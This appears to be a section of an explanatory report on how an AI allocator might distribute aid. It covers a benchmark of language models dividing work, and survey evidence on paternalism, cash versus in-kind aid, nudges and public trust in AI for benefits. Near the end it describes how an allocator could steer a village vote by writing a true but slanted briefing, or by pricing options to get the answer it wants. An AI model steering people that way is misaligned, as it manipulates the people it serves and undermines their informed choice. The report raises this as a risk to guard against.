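Nobody in this experiment was human. The recipients were 12 smaller language models of varying ability, and what the allocator gave out was work, in the form of questions to answer. The researchers counted each question as a job opportunity and so as a benefit. An allocator could send most questions to the ablest recipients and get more right answers for the cost, or spread them around. Its score was the product of the two aims:

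score = (1 − Gini) × (correct answers ÷ cost)

Most of the models concentrated the work on a few recipients. The best model scored 30.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5, then among the most capable, came last with 18.0. A one-line rule that gave each question to whoever had received the fewest so far, with ties going to the best performer, scored 36.5. Choosing a recipient at random scored 27.6, which was better than 15 of the 20 models. Some of the models that people rate most highly in conversation did poorly, partly because they relied on the recipients' initial ratings and gave too little weight to the recipients' later performance.

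The score reflects a choice of values, since someone who cared only about right answers would rank the models differently. The test measures how language models divide resources when someone has to lose out. It involved no steering, because the researchers had computed the recipients' answers in advance and nothing the allocator did could change how they behaved. The low scores may also be poor evidence of how newer models would perform.

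The more lasting concern is that the models' priorities changed easily. Shi and colleagues added to ten models' instructions either a promise of reward for equal distributions or a threat of penalties for unequal ones. Either addition raised the average fairness score by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but usually reduced efficiency. Limiting the length of the models' answers lowered fairness. One model's score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when it had to explain each decision in a single sentence. An official who shortened an allocator's answers to save money could therefore unintentionally make the villagers' grants less equal, even if the written policy stayed the same.

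## Surveys: what payers and recipients accept

Most Americans want aid to poor people to come with limits on what it can buy, while most poor Americans want cash. An AI that asked the public how to distribute aid would therefore get different answers depending on whom it asked. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which people's answers could affect someone else, because people can tell a pollster they respect others' freedom without having to act on it.

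### Deleting the impatient option

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, asked 303 people in Cologne to decide which options a stranger would have. On one menu, the stranger could take €15 in six months, €3 today and €10 in six months, or €5 today and €1 in six months. Participants could delete up to two options and could send advice whether or not they deleted any. Their decisions about the stranger didn't affect their own pay. The stranger ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so deleting one couldn't spare him temptation.

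Across the menus, participants deleted the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% and the most patient one 5%. About 38% of participants never deleted anything. When participants deleted an option, they said in 65% of cases that doing so made the stranger better off, and one explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

Participants restricted strangers just as much when the researchers postponed every payment by a week, so that no option offered money at once. This suggests that their reason was not the lure of immediate rewards, which behavioural economists often use to justify such restrictions. Participants' own tastes better predicted what they did. Patient participants demanded more patience from strangers, and lighter drinkers were keener on raising alcohol taxes elsewhere. Participants also wrongly assumed that strangers would choose much as they would, so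 patient people underestimated how often their stricter limits would block a stranger's choice.

They did take some account of what strangers wanted, and were more lenient towards people who said they were impatient and happy about it than towards people who regretted their impatience. The difference is roughly that between a gambler who thinks the evening was worth it and one who wishes later in the month that he had kept some money back.

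### Groceries or gift cards

Taxpayers may feel differently about benefit recipients than students feel about one another. In *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues (2025) matched each of 1,997 American adults with a food-stamp recipient, who had a one-in-twenty chance of being real. The adult could impose a monthly box of groceries for six months, or let the recipient choose between the box and gift cards. The box cost $55 to $75, and the cards were worth from nothing to $130 a month. Recipients couldn't buy groceries with the cards, but they could use some of them at petrol stations, which sell alcohol, cigarettes and lottery tickets.

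About 80% of the adults imposed the groceries if the cards were worth little enough, and 13% did so even when the cards were worth $130. They don't seem to have acted out of spite, since 90% gave the recipient more than half when they split $50 between him and a random taxpayer. They also don't seem to have been promoting good nutrition, since they imposed a box that matched recipients' usual diet about as often as one that followed the American Heart Association's advice.

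The researchers also asked each adult to pick groceries or cards on the recipient's behalf. Suppose you would pick the cards for a stranger once they were worth $70. If you cared only about her welfare, you should let her choose at a lower value, perhaps $50, because she knows whether she needs the food and you don't. Yet 40% of the adults started picking the cards and started letting the recipient choose at the same value. Ambuehl and colleagues infer that many people dislike giving recipients a choice, even when they expect it to benefit the recipient. The table gives their estimates of how many people would impose groceries when the alternative was $65 in cards.

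| If people... | Share who would impose groceries |
| --- | --- |
| stayed as they are | 52% |
| didn't mind giving recipients a choice | 29% |
| never insisted on food regardless of the cards' value | 44% |
| agreed with recipients about what the food was worth to them | 45% |
| knew how much recipients really valued the food | 29% |

The last row reflects a large mistake by the adults, who thought recipients valued the box at $75 on average, when the actual average was $48. With $60 in cards on offer, the adults believed their decisions denied 13% of recipients the option they would have chosen, but the true figure was 32.5%.

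An allocator could correct that mistake by telling payers what recipients had said. Payers' dislike of giving people a choice is harder to deal with. The preference is real, but satisfying it doesn't protect anyone, so it deserves no more weight than a taxpayer's distaste for beer. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that participants, mainly conservatives, restricted black recipients more than white ones. An allocator that learned its terms by copying payers' decisions might do the same.

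### What recipients want

In *Why Is So Much Redistribution In-Kind and Not in Cash?* (2022), Liscow and Pershing asked Americans to compare cash with a transfer that buys only a bundle of necessities. The public overwhelmingly preferred to give the necessities, largely for paternalistic reasons. A message about the value of choice persuaded some people but didn't reverse the result. A sample of highly educated people was the only one that didn't share the preference.

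People below the poverty line preferred to receive cash, but less strongly than the public preferred to give necessities. According to Liscow's 2020 registry entry for the study, a sizable minority of poor respondents wanted the restricted transfer, and many of them expected it to help them control their spending.

In some poorer countries, recipients prefer food. Ethiopia's main safety-net scheme pays mostly in cash, but *Beneficiary views on cash and in-kind payments* (2020) found that most recipients wanted at least part of their payment in food. No more than 17% wanted only cash in any year. The preference for food grew when food prices rose and was weaker among households near food markets. This suggests that recipients wanted protection from high prices rather than discipline, since a sack of grain feeds a family for just as long after its price doubles. Gadenne and Singhal (2025) point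 out that recipients' preferences in various countries contradict the textbook view that cash is always best. The form of aid can also affect how people feel about the giver. *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?*, by Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki, reports experiments with 3,110 people in Kenya and the United States in which money made aid feel more like a market transaction than food did.

An allocator therefore can't assume that a recipient who accepts a restriction has given in to pressure, or that everybody wants cash. It could ask each villager what they want, and ask again when the price of flour changes.

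Recipients' views on restrictions don't show what they think of having to do something for the money. The wider public's views on such conditions are easy to misread. In *Who's in for no strings?*, Rincón García (2024) asked people to compare policies whose features varied at random, and found that supporters of a universal basic income didn't necessarily prefer it to the alternatives. A poll that finds majority support for basic income is therefore weak evidence that people want an allocator to pay everyone unconditionally.

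### Which nudges do people accept?

Most people in most of the countries surveyed approve of common nudges. *Do Europeans like nudges?* (Reisch and Sunstein, 2016) surveyed representative samples in Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary and Italy. Strong majorities supported the kinds of nudge that democratic governments already use or are seriously considering, such as calorie labels, though support was markedly lower in Hungary and Denmark. *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?* (Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber, 2017) added Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, South Africa and South Korea. Strong majorities approved everywhere except Japan, and approval was highest in China and South Korea.

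Europeans were much less willing to accept a default donation to the Red Cross that they would have to cancel, or subliminal messages in cinemas against smoking and overeating. Both are closer than a calorie label to what an allocator could do, because the allocator controls people's money and could steer them without their noticing. The surveys were mostly about health, safety and the environment, so we can't infer from them whether people would accept a label on a grant.

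### AI in the benefits office

People who claim benefits are warier of AI than people who don't. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, told 987 Americans that a public servant would take eight weeks to handle a claim, while an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but make 5% to 30% more false rejections. Participants rated their preference from 0, "definitely a public servant", to 100, "definitely the AI program". On average, they were willing to give up 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved. In a British survey about Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, the 1,462 participants were willing to give up 5 points. When the AI was as fast and accurate as the public servant, British participants still slightly preferred the human, with an average answer of 45.

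In both the United States and Britain, claimants were about six points less willing than other people to accept AI. Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness, by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, even though the British participants could earn money for guessing correctly. Knowing a claimant didn't clearly make their guesses more accurate. British claimants guessed non-claimants' views almost exactly. These gaps are small, but they mean that an allocator designed to suit the average citizen would mostly suit people who will never depend on it.

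Recent polls ask broader questions and get cooler answers:

- Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 2,000 British adults for the charity Nesta. Of these, 41% thought AI dangerous and unfit for use in the public sector, while 29% wanted it widely adopted.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,330 American adults what type of impact AI would have over the next ten years on "the effectiveness of government services". It found that 24% expected a positive impact and 31% a negative one.
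- Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on loans, parole or priority for a medical procedure. The survey didn't ask about benefits.

None of these surveys asked whether an AI should be allowed to decide what people have to do to get paid. Respondents may not separate that question from the use of AI in general. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), some people worried about AI making the decisions even though the assistant they discussed only gave information about food stamps.

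### Approving a rule for others

Suppose the allocator asks the ten villagers whether grants should come on a card that buys only food, rent and medicine, and eight say yes. It then asks who would like such a card for themselves, and two say yes. At least six of the eight would therefore restrict their neighbours' spending but have not agreed to restrict their own. If the card is meant for the holder's own good, the allocator can give cards to the two who want them and cash to everyone else.

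That solution doesn't work for a rule that protects other people, because a man who keeps blocking the irrigation channel is unlikely to volunteer for a penalty. Majority approval counts for more with such a rule, although the majority could still back a penalty that is far too harsh. Most survey respondents, unlike the players who voted on DeepMind's allocation rules, never have to live under the rule they approve. *Behavioral Economics and Public Opinion*, by the researchers who ran the nudge surveys, accepts that people's answers can't settle the moral questions.

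Even a recipient's own agreement depends on what else is on offer. Liscow and Pershing found that the public would support a larger transfer if it came as necessities, and that poor respondents seemed to prefer this to a smaller transfer in cash. They suggest that restricted aid may therefore suit both taxpayers and recipients. That is reasonable if taxpayers won't give as much in cash, but an allocator that sets both amounts can set them to get the answer it wants. A recipient who values the box of groceries at $48 will choose it over $40 in gift cards, but will choose $60 in gift cards over the box. To learn what she wants, the allocator would have to offer her options that cost it the same, and pay her basic grant whatever she answers.

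An allocator could also influence what people think before it asks them. In the gift-card experiment, the researchers told about half the adults that drinking is common among food-stamp recipients and that petrol-station cards can buy alcohol. They told the rest that drinking is no more common among recipients than among Americans generally, and that recipients spend half as much on alcohol as the typical adult. Both briefings were true. The researchers estimated that 17% of the first group would insist on groceries whatever the cards were worth, compared with about 12% of the second. An allocator that wrote the briefing for a village vote could shift the result in the same way without lying, so someone else should write both the briefing and the question.

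### Conditions that people choose for themselves

Some people want to be held to a condition, like the poor Americans who hoped a restricted transfer would help them control their spending. A *commitment contract* lets someone choose a condition in advance and stake money on meeting it. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested one with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers could deposit their own money in an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity.

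Of the smokers offered the contract, 11% signed. After six months, those who had received the offer, whether or not they signed, were on average three percentage points more likely to pass the test than a comparison group. The difference remained in surprise tests at 12 months. This amounts to about three extra quitters for every 100 smokers offered the contract. If all three were signers, the contract worked for about one in four of those who signed and did nothing for the 89 who didn't, some of whom presumably wanted to quit too. Conly could fairly say that a voluntary scheme misses most of the people it is meant to help.

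The allocator could offer the gambler a contract, without paying him to sign it, under which he forfeits 20 of his 100 units if he bets that month. The stake should be small enough that he can still eat without it, since he would already have lost money betting that month.
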